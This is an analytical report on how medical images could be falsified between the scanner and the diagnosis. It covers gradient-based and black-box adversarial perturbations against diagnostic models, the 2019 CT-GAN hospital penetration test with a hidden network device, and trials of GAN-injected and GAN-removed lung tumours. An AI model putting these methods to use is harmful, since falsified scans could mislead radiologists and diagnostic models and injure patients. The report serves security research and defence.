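# Where Adversarial Perturbations Could Enter Clinical Imaging Pipelines

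## How a medical image travels from scanner to diagnosis, and two ways to falsify it

A clinical imaging pipeline is the chain of machines and software that carries a medical image from the scanner to the person who reads it. In most hospitals the chain is now fully digital, and it increasingly includes a machine-learning model that searches the image for disease or measures an organ. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 692 AI algorithms by December 2023, 531 of them for radiology, according to *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024).

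An attacker can make models of this kind give a different answer by altering an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Computer scientists call this alteration an adversarial perturbation and have studied it on deep neural networks since 2013. The attacker in a laboratory study usually already has the image, but an attacker in a hospital must first gain access to it somewhere between the scanner and the diagnosis. Anyone with that access could also falsify the image in a much simpler way, such as painting in a tumour.

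### From the scanner to the radiologist

*Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues (2020), describes the usual sequence after a doctor orders a scan, such as a chest CT. Staff register the patient and enter the order, and the radiology information system (RIS), which tracks orders and reports, schedules the appointment. A technologist then performs the scan and checks it, and a radiologist reads it.

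In a CT scanner, an X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the far side record how much radiation gets through at each angle. A computer then reconstructs images of slices of the body from these measurements. The traditional method, filtered back projection, filters the measurements to offset blurring and then projects them back across the image (*Application of Deep Learning Algorithm–Based Image Reconstruction*, 2026). Iterative reconstruction, which refines the image in repeated rounds, has gradually replaced this method, according to the 2025 article *AI for image quality and patient safety in CT and MRI*. Some newer systems use a neural network instead. The result is a stack of slices, each at least 512 by 512 pixels, in which each pixel value represents the density of the tissue at that point. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), a study of tampering with CT scans,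 reports that a lung scan can contain over 157 million such values.

The workstation beside the scanner, typically a Windows PC, sends the slices on in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard file format and network protocol for medical images. According to the DICOM organisation's overview, the standard dates from 1993 and is in almost every radiology device. A DICOM file consists of a header, with details such as the patient's name, and the pixel data, which typically make up more than 99% of the file (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020, *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*). Machines use DICOM network commands to test a connection (C-ECHO), search an archive (C-FIND), retrieve images (C-GET) and write them (C-STORE). According to *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), strangers may be able to issue such commands to a server that faces the internet.

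The files go to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the servers and network that receive, store and deliver a hospital's images. Files crossing the network are data in motion, and files stored on the server, on a radiologist's computer or on a disc that a patient brings from another hospital are data at rest. The radiologist opens the scan in viewing software, most often on a workstation in the department but sometimes on a home PC or a phone.

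A diagnostic model usually runs as a side branch off the image archive (PACS). In the hospital group where Chatterjee and colleagues work, CT scanners send studies to the PACS, which forwards eligible ones to a cloud server. The server selects and runs the algorithm, then returns overlay images for the radiologist to check. Their algorithm looked for fatty liver on abdominal scans, but a lung model could be connected the same way. Over 60 days, the system processed 991 studies, averaging 2.8 minutes each. Other hospitals use similar arrangements; the 2026 survey *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes a platform called ROCKET on which radiologists can accept the model's findings, reject them, or request revisions.

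Some images take a much shorter route that involves no scanner or technologist. A patient photographs a mole or a rash with a phone and uploads the picture for a clinician or a model to analyze. Cawthra and colleagues do not list patients among the people who interact with the archive, so their risk assessment does not cover this route.

### Entry points and their reach

An entry point is a place on the route where someone could alter the image before anyone reads it. This is different from how an intruder gets into the building or the network. A phishing email to an administrative assistant may give an intruder access to the hospital's computers, but the intruder would change the pixels somewhere else.

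Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, sort positions in a hospital's network by which images an intruder could reach from each: one machine's images, all new scans, all scans, or one physician's scans. This is more useful than the coarser division by Mirsky and colleagues, who count the wiring between scanners and archive among the places that give access to every scan. An intruder there could reach new scans but not those already in storage.

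| Entry point | Images within reach | Who receives the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction software or scanner workstation | New images from that scanner | Everyone further along the route |
| Network between scanners and archive | New images that cross that stretch | Everyone further along the route |
| PACS server, or an RIS server with control over it | All images, old and new | Anyone who opens the image after the change |
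| Disc from another hospital | The images on the disc | Everyone at the receiving hospital |
| Radiologist's workstation or viewing software | That radiologist's cases | That radiologist |
| Link to the diagnostic model, or the model's server | Studies that the archive forwards | The model |
| Patient's phone | That patient's own photos | Whoever, or whatever, assesses the photo |

Once the archive has forwarded a copy of the scan to the model, two copies exist. Someone who alters only the forwarded copy can mislead the model while the radiologist sees the original. Altering only what the radiologist's viewer displays does not change the model's answer, and an invisible perturbation there would achieve nothing unless the viewer ran its own model.

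Timing also limits the attacker. If the model analyses a scan within a few minutes, an intruder who edits the stored file an hour after the scan is probably too late to affect the model's output, though the radiologist may still see the altered image. Mirsky and colleagues expect attackers to rely on automated malware, partly because a diagnosis can immediately follow the scan. An attacker may also perturb an image that no model will analyse. The server that Chatterjee and colleagues built received 2,697 studies and rejected 1,706 on technical grounds, such as slice thickness, before any algorithm ran.

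### Adversarial perturbations

Write the image as a list of pixel values, $x$, and the model as a function, $f$, that turns an image into an answer. An adversarial perturbation is a second list, $d$, with one small number per pixel. The attacker adds it to the image:

$$x' = x + d, \qquad |d_i| \le e \ \text{ for every pixel } i, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

The limit $e$ keeps the change too small to see. In an example from Levy and colleagues, adding faint noise to a chest X-ray changes a model's output from "healthy" at 99.6% confidence to "pneumonia" at 99.9%.

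Random noise of the same strength would almost never do this. To see why, suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 262,144 pixels in one slice, where each weight is either +0.0001 or −0.0001. If every pixel moves up or down at random by one grey level, the changes mostly cancel and the score shifts by about 0.05. If each pixel instead moves in the direction that raises the score, the changes add up and the score rises by 26. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they often behave roughly like one over very small changes, so an attacker has to find the right direction for each pixel.

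The most direct way uses gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, here one per pixel, which gives the rate at which the model's error grows as that pixel gets brighter. Engineers train a network by computing the slopes for its internal weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the slopes for the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. In the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method,

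$$d = e \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

where $L$ measures the error on image $x$ with correct answer $y$, and the sign function keeps only "brighter" or "darker". Stronger versions take many small steps and, after each one, pull any pixel that has strayed too far back within the limit. All of this requires the model's internal weights. An attack with full knowledge of the target is a white-box attack.

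A black-box attack does not require that knowledge. In one kind, the attacker repeatedly submits slightly different versions of the image and estimates the slopes from changes in the model's confidence. Some methods need only the predicted label and search along the boundary where it changes. According to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025), recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to a public cloud service, but an outsider has no obvious way to query a model that only receives scans from a hospital archive.

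The other kind of black-box attack uses a surrogate, a model that the attacker owns. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to compute $d$, then adds it to the image in the hope that the target model also errs. This often works because models trained on the same task tend to have similar boundaries between their answers, but Levy and colleagues stress that success is not guaranteed.

Researchers disagree about how much a real attacker would know. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, consider black-box attacks the most realistic case for medical systems. Levy and colleagues argue that the hospital's model usually comes inside a commercial product, which an attacker could buy and take apart. That would presumably require software that runs on the customer's own machines, since a buyer can't take apart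 a service that runs only on the vendor's servers.

### Content edits

A content edit changes what the image shows. The attacker adds a tumour, removes one, or moves a fracture from one patient's X-ray to another's. A person looking at the edited image sees a different medical situation, and a model that works properly will report a different one too.

A crude way to falsify a scan is to paste in a piece of another scan, or to cover a lesion with a copied patch of healthy tissue. Mirsky and colleagues give several reasons why it is hard to fool a radiologist this way. Each CT scanner leaves its own local noise pattern, so a patch from elsewhere may not match its surroundings. Tumours are usually attached to nearby anatomy such as the lung wall, and these attachments are awkward to redraw by hand. A CT scan is also a volume, so the forgery must be consistent from slice to slice.

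In the realistic form, a generative model, which is a network trained to produce images, fills in the altered region to match the surrounding anatomy. In 2020, Bortsova and colleagues thought this was difficult because such models were hard to train, needed large datasets and sometimes changed parts of the image that the attacker wanted to keep. Noise below a small limit, however, was sure to look natural, so they concluded that perturbations were more feasible and therefore more likely.

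That argument is weaker now because a forger no longer needs to train a model. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used ten image editors that take written instructions, including general-purpose products such as GPT-Image, to add lesions to 30,000 healthy scans and remove them from 30,000 diseased ones. But the images were two-dimensional (chest X-rays, brain MRI images and photographs of the retina), and while the researchers refined their instructions, another AI model, not a panel of radiologists, judged whether trial edits were convincing.

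Radiologists struggle to recognize wholly synthetic images, which an attacker could substitute for real ones. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. Before they knew the study's purpose, only 41% of the radiologists noticed AI-generated images. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A fake lesion added to a real scan may be harder or easier to detect than a wholly synthetic image.

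Some alterations fall between perturbations and content edits. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had a generative model redraw whole chest X-rays, using the target model's gradients to steer it towards versions that the target would get wrong. On a single-disease task, the target's score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, yet clinicians read 95.9% of the altered images the same way as the originals. Those images worked as perturbations even though there was no limit on how much each pixel could change. When the target had to judge many diseases at once, the clinicians' reading stayed the same for only 73.8% of the images, so roughly a quarter had become content edits, perhaps by accident. Whether a clinician's reading changes is therefore a better way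 to separate the two categories than a per-pixel limit.

### Four questions

Four questions are enough to compare one case of tampering with another.

1. What access does the attacker need? A patient with a phone already has it. An outsider who wants to change a stored CT must get into the hospital's network, while an employee may be halfway there: Mirsky and colleagues cite a report that attributes 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to insiders.

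2. What must the attacker know about the model? For a content edit the answer can be nothing at all, not even whether the hospital uses one. A perturbation requires the model's weights, the chance to query it many times, or a surrogate that resembles it closely enough.

3. Whom or what must the attacker fool: the model, a human reader, or both? If a radiologist checks every result, a perturbation changes the model's finding but leaves the radiologist an apparently normal picture that contradicts it. It does most damage where software decides alone, for instance in an automated insurance check. A good content edit can mislead both.

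4. Has anyone seen it happen outside a test? NIST lists a few real attempts to deceive image-recognition systems, and they are mostly unsophisticated. In the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. In another case researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred the images and had not calculated a perturbation. Neither case involved a hospital, but in both the attackers supplied the image themselves, as a patient with a phone does.

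## A hospital test: a hidden device between a CT scanner and the archive

Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an intruder could get between a CT scanner and the image archive at a hospital in Israel. The hospital had authorised this break-in, known as a penetration test, to learn about its own weaknesses. Their 2019 paper describes the test along with a separate experiment in which they added and removed lung tumours in scans from a public dataset.

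### Thirty seconds in the CT room

The hospital had given permission for the test, but its staff did not know how or when it would happen, according to Ben-Gurion University's copy of the April 2019 Washington Post article *Hospital viruses*. The testers waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then went in and found the CT scanner's room. They connected a small device between the scanner's workstation and the PACS network and hid it under an access panel in the floor. Installing it took 30 seconds, and nobody questioned why Mirsky, one of the testers, was there.

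The device was a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, with an adapter that gave it a second network port. Traffic entered through one port and left through the other, making the device a man-in-the-middle that could read, and potentially change, what two other machines sent each other. It had no network address of its own, so other machines were unlikely to detect it. The testers also glued on a 3D-printed logo of the scanner's manufacturer to make the device less conspicuous to anyone who lifted the panel.

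A hidden Wi-Fi connection let the testers connect to the device from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. From there they could check that it was working and change its "target identifier", presumably the name or number of the patient whose scans it was to pick out. An attacker would therefore need to enter the CT room only once.

### What the traffic contained

To check that they could capture a scan, the testers put a medical dummy through the scanner. The scan crossed the network twice, once in clear text to an internal web viewing service and once to the PACS storage server over TLS, the protocol that normally encrypts web traffic. The testers were surprised to find that the contents of the second copy were in clear text too. The Washington Post reported that the hospital had tried to use encryption but had configured it incorrectly. The newspaper first said that patients' names and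 ID numbers were encrypted, then corrected the article to say that the hospital encrypted nothing it sent over its network.

Within 10 minutes the device had also picked up the usernames and passwords of more than 27 doctors and other staff. It could do this without breaking into anything because staff were logging in to web pages that sent passwords unencrypted, and the network was distributing those messages to many machines. The passwords might be more useful to an attacker than the device's position on the cable, because a doctor's login could give access to scans already in storage. The testers do not report using any of the logins.

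The two copies complicate tampering. Someone who altered only the copy sent to the web viewer would mislead people using that viewer, but the archive would still store the true scan. A diagnostic model that receives its scans from the archive, as in the hospital group that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, would therefore analyse the true scan. To mislead the model, the device would have to alter the copy sent to the archive over TLS.

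It is less certain that the device could alter the scans. Some TLS settings leave data readable but attach a check value, computed with a secret key, that reveals any change. Mirsky and colleagues do not say whether the hospital's faulty set-up worked this way. If it did, an intruder would have to pose as the archive to the scanner and as the scanner to the archive, which works only if the machines do not check each other's identity.

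### Interception and alteration

According to the paper's abstract, the team "intercepted and manipulated" CT scans in an active hospital network. But the paper's detailed account of the test describes only interception, illustrated with a captured CT slice of the dummy. The US health department's summary, *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), also lists intercepted scans and captured passwords among the effects and doesn't mention any altered scans.

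Elsewhere in the same briefing, HHS overstated the result, writing that the researchers had manipulated CT and MRI scanning equipment. The test involved no MRI scanner, and the CT scanner worked normally. The device handled the images only after they had left the scanner's workstation.

It is fair to say that the testers could have altered at least the clear-text copy, because a device that relays every piece of a file can substitute a different piece, and nothing in an ordinary unencrypted connection would expose a deliberate change. But they changed no patient's image and delivered no adversarial perturbation to a working diagnostic model. We also can't infer from one night at one hospital how often such a break-in would succeed elsewhere.

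### Why the cable suits either kind of change

A device on the cable would add a perturbation the same way it would edit a scan's content, by holding back part of the scan, replacing some pixel values and sending the result on. Medical scans are usually uncompressed, as Mirsky and colleagues note, so neither change has to alter the file size.

The delay might not expose the attacker either. A lung scan of 157 million values is roughly 300 megabytes at two bytes per value. Over a 100-megabit connection, a device that waited for the entire scan before forwarding it would add about 25 seconds, plus the time needed to compute the change. That computing time could be significant because a Raspberry Pi runs neural networks slowly, and the account of the hospital test does not describe running the tumour software on one.

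Unlike a tumour edit, an adversarial perturbation requires knowledge of the model, which access to the cable does not provide. In an arrangement like the one Chatterjee and colleagues built, the model's findings go back to the archive, not the scanner, so an intruder with only the hidden device could not see them. The attacker would need to bring a copy of the model or a surrogate, and the device would have to calculate a new perturbation for each scan or apply a pattern prepared in advance.

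The general requirements of the two attacks give some reason to expect content edits here. The hospital test isn't evidence for one attack over the other, because the testers never had to make either one work.

### Other targets on the same network

The cable was one of several targets that Mirsky and colleagues marked on a map of a typical hospital imaging network, which they based on the technical literature, commercial products and their own surveys of hospitals. The map separates targets that expose every scan from those that expose only some. In HHS's version, the targets that expose every scan are the scanner workstations, the data travelling from them to the archive, and the archive server. Those that expose only some are the web server for viewing scans in a browser and the computers on which doctors or patients open them. Mirsky and colleagues also include the radiology information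 system among the targets that expose every scan.

From the position tested, the device can reach fewer images than the map suggests. A device on one scanner's cable handles only that scanner's new images. To handle images from several scanners, it would have to sit further along, where their traffic comes together.

An attacker could reach these targets remotely or on the premises. A remote attack could start with a system exposed to the internet, such as a web viewer, or with a deceptive email. An obvious recipient is the department's administrative assistant, whose computer often has both email and access to the imaging network for managing appointments. A technician might install a fraudulent software update. An intruder could also start at a partner clinic linked to the hospital, on a doctor's laptop, or elsewhere in the hospital, and then move from machine to machine. Hospitals cannot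 simply disconnect the imaging network, because doctors in other departments need to see the scans.

An attacker might pose as a maintenance engineer, bribe an employee or already work at the hospital. An unlocked workstation or an exposed network socket would then be enough to get started. Poorly secured Wi-Fi could let the attacker connect without entering a restricted area. The 2019 testers used a method that requires visiting the hospital, so it is a poor choice for an attacker who is in another country or wants to target many hospitals. But they did not need to find a flaw in the scanner's or the archive's software.

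### Whether the weakness persists

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment in a working radiology department. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026), which reviews earlier demonstrations of attacks, still cites the 2019 paper as its example of image tampering. In *MalDicom* (2023), Mishra and Bagade recreated the position between scanner and archive, but they used three computers outside a hospital, and their aim was to deliver malware.

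The closest thing to a follow-up is a German study, *Sicherheit medizintechnischer Protokolle im Krankenhaus* (Saatjohann, Ising and colleagues, 2022). The team built a program that searches a network for outdated or badly configured machines, and ran it at a large radiology centre and two hospitals during normal operation. In earlier trials, one medical device had stopped working when probed and needed a factory reset, so the team slowed the searches down, and some took several days. The most common problems were software that its makers no longer supported and insecure default passwords.

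The program found no DICOM servers. The IT departments told the team that the archives communicated only with network addresses staff had entered in advance. This restriction is useful against a stranger who plugs a laptop into a wall socket, but it would probably not have stopped the 2019 device, which sat on an approved scanner's cable and relayed traffic the archive expected. Encryption would have been a more relevant obstacle, but IT managers at medical institutions told Saatjohann and colleagues that practically nobody uses TLS for DICOM.

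The penetration tests published in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern neighbouring systems. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, commissioned tests of two hospital information systems, the software that manages patient records across a hospital. Both are among the most commonly used, according to the testers' own announcement, ATHENE's *Security Vulnerabilities uncovered in Hospital Information Systems* (2025). heise online's *BSI study* reports that missing encryption made it possible to read or change data in transit. Even where the systems used TLS, they often failed to verify the identity of the system at the other end of the connection. The same failure would let an intruder pose as a hospital's archive. The manufacturers had fixed most of the flaws by the time the results were published.

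According to heise online's *BSI studies reveal patchy IT security in healthcare*, those tests took place in environments that two hospitals had set up with anonymised data, so they provide little evidence about cabling and physical access in a real radiology department. The same project also concluded that hospitals use DICOM almost entirely without its security features, but BSI based that part of the work on freely available documents, not new measurements. In Switzerland, the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC) examined three more hospital information systems and found serious flaws, according to its *Summarischer Bericht KIS* (2025), but these systems were not imaging archives either.

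The security firm IOActive wrote in *Penetration Testing of the DICOM Protocol* (2025) that TLS is still used inconsistently with DICOM and that its testers commonly encounter insecure DICOM set-ups. IOActive gave no figures, and because it sells such tests, it has a reason to stress how much they find. Still, its account agrees with what the German IT managers said and with what the vendor of the hospital's PACS told Mirsky and colleagues in 2019, that its customers did not encrypt this traffic. Many hospitals probably still send scans unencrypted over their internal networks, although none of these sources gives the share that do.

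How easily an intruder could reach that traffic depends partly on the network's layout. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a November 2025 white paper on radiology and radiation therapy, describes a firewall between medical equipment and general hospital traffic as preferable, but notes that equipment can also sit directly on the wider network. Such a firewall would make it harder to reach a scanner from a compromised office computer, but it would do much less against a device under the floor of the CT room, because that device would be on the scanner's side of the firewall.

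## Adding and removing lung tumours in CT scans

Mirsky and colleagues wrote a program called CT-GAN to add and remove lung tumours in CT scans, and tested its output on three radiologists and a cancer-screening model. The scans came from LIDC-IDRI, a free collection of lung CTs.

### How CT-GAN alters a scan

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator scores images as real or fake. Training continues until the discriminator can't reliably tell the generator's images from real ones. Mirsky and colleagues trained their GANs for inpainting, which means filling a blank region so that it fits its surroundings. They cut small cubes out of real scans, blanked the centre of each cube and had the generator fill it in.

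The training examples determine what such a network adds to a scan. The team trained one GAN on 169 nodules (small round masses in the lung) between 10 and 16 mm across, large enough to suggest cancer, so it fills every hole with a nodule. They trained a second GAN on harmless specks under 3 mm, so it fills the hole with more or less healthy tissue. They expanded the 169 nodules into 11,323 training samples by flipping, shifting and rotating them. Each GAN took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

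To alter a scan, CT-GAN works through five stages:

1. It chooses a location. To add a tumour, it can simply pick a random spot near the middle of the left or right half of a central slice, which worked in 99.1% of 888 scans. To remove one, it uses existing nodule-detection software to find the largest nodule.
2. It cuts out a small cube around that spot and rescales it, because proportions differ from scan to scan.
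3. It blanks the centre of the cube, and the generator fills it in, using the rest of the cube as context.
4. It returns the cube to its original proportions. Rescaling blurs the picture, so the software measures the noise in the original cube and adds random noise of the same strength.
5. It blends the new cube with the old one and pastes the result back. Each value becomes $wg + (1-w)o$, where $g$ is the generated value, $o$ is the original value, and the weight $w$ shrinks towards the edge of the cube so that no border shows.

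The software can then repeat the process. When removing tumours, it continues until it finds no nodule over 3 mm. It injects at most four tumours, because patients with exactly four large nodules have a higher risk of a cancer diagnosis.

According to Mirsky and colleagues, CT-GAN alters a scan in milliseconds without manual work, so it could finish before even a prompt reading, which a forger using Photoshop by hand probably could not. Automation also helps when the imaging network has no internet connection, because the attacker can't control the forgery from outside. It would also let malicious code inside a viewing program alter a scan as the radiologist opens it. However, nobody checks the result. The quick way of choosing a location failed in roughly eight of the 888 scans, and an unattended program might have sent those scans on with a tumour in an absurd place.

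### The blind trial

The three radiologists, who had two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 complete lung scans, looking for nodules over 3 mm and spending about ten minutes on each scan. Nobody told them the purpose of the experiment or that some scans had been altered. Sixty scans were altered, 30 by adding between one and four tumours to scans of healthy patients and 30 by removing every nodule from scans of patients with cancer. The screening model, which had won a $1 million lung-cancer competition in 2017, analysed the same scans.

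| Reader | Added cancer accepted as real (of 30 patients) | Removed cancer missed (of 30) | Real cancer found (of 10) | Healthy patient called healthy (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 (2 years) | 29 | 28 | 9 | 10 |
| Radiologist 2 (5 years) | 30 | 27 | 10 | 10 |
| Radiologist 3 (7 years) | 30 | 26 | 10 | 10 |
| Screening model | 30 | 26 | 10 | 10 |

The last two columns show that all four readers performed well on the genuine scans. The radiologists thought that all of the added tumours needed follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. When asked afterwards, only radiologist 2 had noticed anything odd, which was some noise around one removal. Mirsky and colleagues suggest inattentional blindness as an explanation, the tendency to overlook something obvious while concentrating on a different task.

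The percentages in the paper don't all agree with its table. By the counts above, the radiologists accepted 89 of 90 additions (99%) and missed 81 of 90 removals (90%). The introduction gives 99% and 94%, and the results section gives 99.2% and 95.8%. The 99.2% fits if the screening model is counted as a fourth reader, but neither removal figure follows from the counts per patient. The introduction also says the model misdiagnosed every tampered patient, but in the table it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours CT-GAN had removed. These discrepancies don't change the overall result much.

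Mirsky and colleagues call CT-GAN an effective adversarial attack on machine learning, but they didn't need to know anything about the screening model to mislead it. CT-GAN changed the content of the scans, and the model mostly classified the altered scans correctly based on what they now showed.

### The same radiologists after a warning

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack, gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind, and asked them to mark fake tumours, real tumours and places where the attack had removed a tumour.

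The warning barely helped the radiologists detect removals. They made 30 judgements about places where CT-GAN had erased a nodule and recognised the erasure in two, both times radiologist 2. They also reported five erasures where the software had changed nothing, so most of their reports of erasure were wrong. Additions were easier to detect. The radiologists told fake tumours from real ones with 61% accuracy, partly because radiologist 2 spotted a pattern that revealed several of the fakes. According to the results section, 70% of additions and 90% of removals still succeeded, but the introduction gives these figures as 60% and 87%.

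The readers had little confidence in their verdicts. Mirsky and colleagues expect that a radiologist this likely to be mistaken may decide not to report a suspicion. That seems reasonable, since telling a colleague that a patient's cancer is a forgery is a serious step when the cancer may be real.

### Tumours pasted in automatically

An attacker would have no reason to train a GAN if a much simpler program could do the same thing, so the team built a crude alternative. They cut ten real tumours out of scans, removed the background tissue, and had a program paste them into ten healthy scans at locations chosen the way CT-GAN chooses them. Radiologist 2 then spent about two hours sorting these ten scans from ten scans of patients who had a tumour.

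The radiologist identified all ten pasted tumours as fake. The program had not matched them to the surrounding anatomy, so airways were cut off mid-course, borders did not line up, and the noise in the patches differed from that in the nearby tissue. This is the paper's best evidence that a content edit has to fit its surroundings to go undetected by an expert.

But radiologist 2 also called three of the ten genuine scans fake. Suppose one in every 1,000 tumours that reach a hospital's radiologists is a pasted forgery, and they perform as radiologist 2 did. For every 1,000 tumours, they would catch the one forgery and call about 300 real tumours fake. Both rates are uncertain because the samples are so small. Three in ten is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and ten out of ten with a detection rate as low as 70%.

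Mirsky and colleagues compare CT-GAN with pasted tumours unfairly when they conclude that pasted tumours cannot trick a radiologist, while CT-GAN succeeds nearly every time. CT-GAN's near-perfect score came from radiologists who suspected nothing, but radiologist 2, who judged the pasted tumours, was looking for forgeries. In the trial after the warning, which is the proper comparison, 60% or 70% of CT-GAN's additions succeeded. None of the pasted tumours did, so the gap is still large. However, nobody showed the pasted tumours to an unsuspecting radiologist, and the paper reports no test of them on the screening model, so a crude edit might do better in practice than this result implies. A patient forger who placed and retouched a single tumour by hand might also do better.

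How realistic an edit must be therefore depends mostly on who looks at the scan, and how. A crude edit may be enough to deceive a busy clerk or an automated system, but an edit probably needs to be realistic to make a specialist order a biopsy after studying the scan for ten minutes.

### What the readers did not have

The study tested only three radiologists. Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding more would probably not change the results, because the three agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). This agreement shows that the result does not depend on one careless reader. But no thoracic specialist with 20 years of experience took part, so the study can't show how well one would have done.

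The trial also covered only one form of one disease, separate round nodules, and the added nodules averaged 14.4 mm. The paper includes an example of brain tumours added to an MRI scan, but no radiologist evaluated them. The training data and test scans both came from LIDC-IDRI, so the experiment provides little evidence about scans from a hospital whose machines produce different noise.

Probably the most important limitation of the test is that the radiologists judged each scan without earlier scans or a clinical history that might contradict it. In a hospital, somebody may notice a removed tumour if last year's scan shows a nodule and this year's does not, unless the attacker has changed the old scan as well. An added tumour is more likely to be discovered later, because a biopsy would find nothing and the next scan may show a clear lung. Mirsky and colleagues found that they could make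 a false tumour appear to grow from one scan to the next, though they left this feature out of the version they tested. Using it would require the attacker to still have access months later.

They also point out that some attackers would not need the deception to last. A candidate falsely diagnosed with cancer might withdraw from an election before a follow-up scan comes back clean. When an attacker removes a tumour from a scan, even a short delay in diagnosis can harm the patient. A reading experiment can't measure how long the deception would last in either case.

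### Later edits to X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Later studies have used more readers and newer image generators, but many of them concern fully synthetic images, which are a poor stand-in for an edited scan. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They used two commercial image generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to produce chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. The generator worked from a text description alone in half the cases, and in the other half it also received a real, normal X-ray and added the disease to it.

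Four radiologists judged 1,280 of these fakes, mixed with 320 real X-rays of sick patients. They correctly identified as fake 56.1% of the images made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those that started from a real X-ray. They wrongly called 7.6% of the real images fake. The radiologists knew that they were looking for AI-generated images, but not that fakes made up 80% of the set, which is far more than a hospital would see.

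A likely reason is that most of the details that would otherwise give the fake away come from a real image. In the study of 17 radiologists that RSNA publicised, signs of synthetic X-rays included unnaturally straight spines and overly symmetrical lungs. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also lists overly smooth bones and uniform noise. A forger who adds one lesion to a genuine X-ray keeps the patient's own spine and ribs. However, the generators that Wang and colleagues used redrew a good deal more than the disease. Their images had average similarity scores of 0.68 and 0.61 when compared with the original X-rays, where 1 means identical. An edit confined to one spot might be even harder to notice.

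Comparison with a real image helped radiologists spot the fakes. Wang and colleagues took the edited X-rays that a radiologist had missed and showed each one beside a real X-ray of a patient with the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's generator and 84.4% for Google's, where guessing would give 50%. Radiologists don't normally have such a pair to compare, and when they open an earlier scan of the same patient, they are not usually trying to work out which one is real.

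For tumours in CT, the closest successor to the 2019 trial is *FreeTumor* (2025), in which 13 board-certified radiologists tried to tell real tumours from synthetic ones in whole CT volumes. More than half of the readers took 28 of the 45 synthetic tumours for real. This is weaker deception than CT-GAN achieved in its blind trial and close to what it achieved after the warning, as expected, since the 13 radiologists also knew that some tumours were fake. In *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), a single radiologist viewed 100 nodules cropped from their surroundings, accepting 20 of the 50 synthetic ones as real and rejecting 14 of the 50 real ones, nearly the same false-alarm rate as in the test of pasted tumours.

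The result also holds for scans that map a radioactive tracer in the body. *LesionStudio* (2026) inserted 30 fake lesions into such scans, and a physician found 26 of them, so most were visible. The physician's ratings of which lesions were fake had an AUC of 0.49. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake lesion gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With one reader and 30 insertions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.64.

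Removal has had less attention. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) erased lesions from mammograms to give cancer-detection models more healthy examples to train on. Their network repainted only the marked area around each lesion. A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 edited and 30 genuine mammograms without knowing which was which, and scored the edited ones only slightly lower for realism. This is limited evidence that the edits were convincing, because the radiologist often gave the genuine mammograms just two or three points out of five, and complained of low contrast and cropped tissue in the collection. Six other radiologists rated a further sample of edited images and found large erasures less convincing than small ones. An attacker might therefore find small, early cancers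 easiest to hide.

### Wholly synthetic images

A forger could also replace a patient's entire scan with a synthetic one, and studies vary widely on how well radiologists recognise such images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes the study with the most radiologists, a July 2026 study by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh. Its 182 radiologists recognised 75.0% of the AI-generated images and 83.4% of the real ones. CT was the hardest type at 70% and X-rays the easiest at 91%, but the study used 30 images in all, so the difference could be chance. Only 24% of answers were correct for the most convincing fake, a head CT.

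In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists who felt able to say which image was synthetic were right only 50.4% of the time. The review *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging* cites a test in which only one of 117 participants, 55 of them radiologists, could reliably tell synthetic mammograms from real ones. Radiologists did better in *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), where they correctly identified 74% of synthetic X-rays and 86% of real ones, and reached 96.7% accuracy when they voted as a group.

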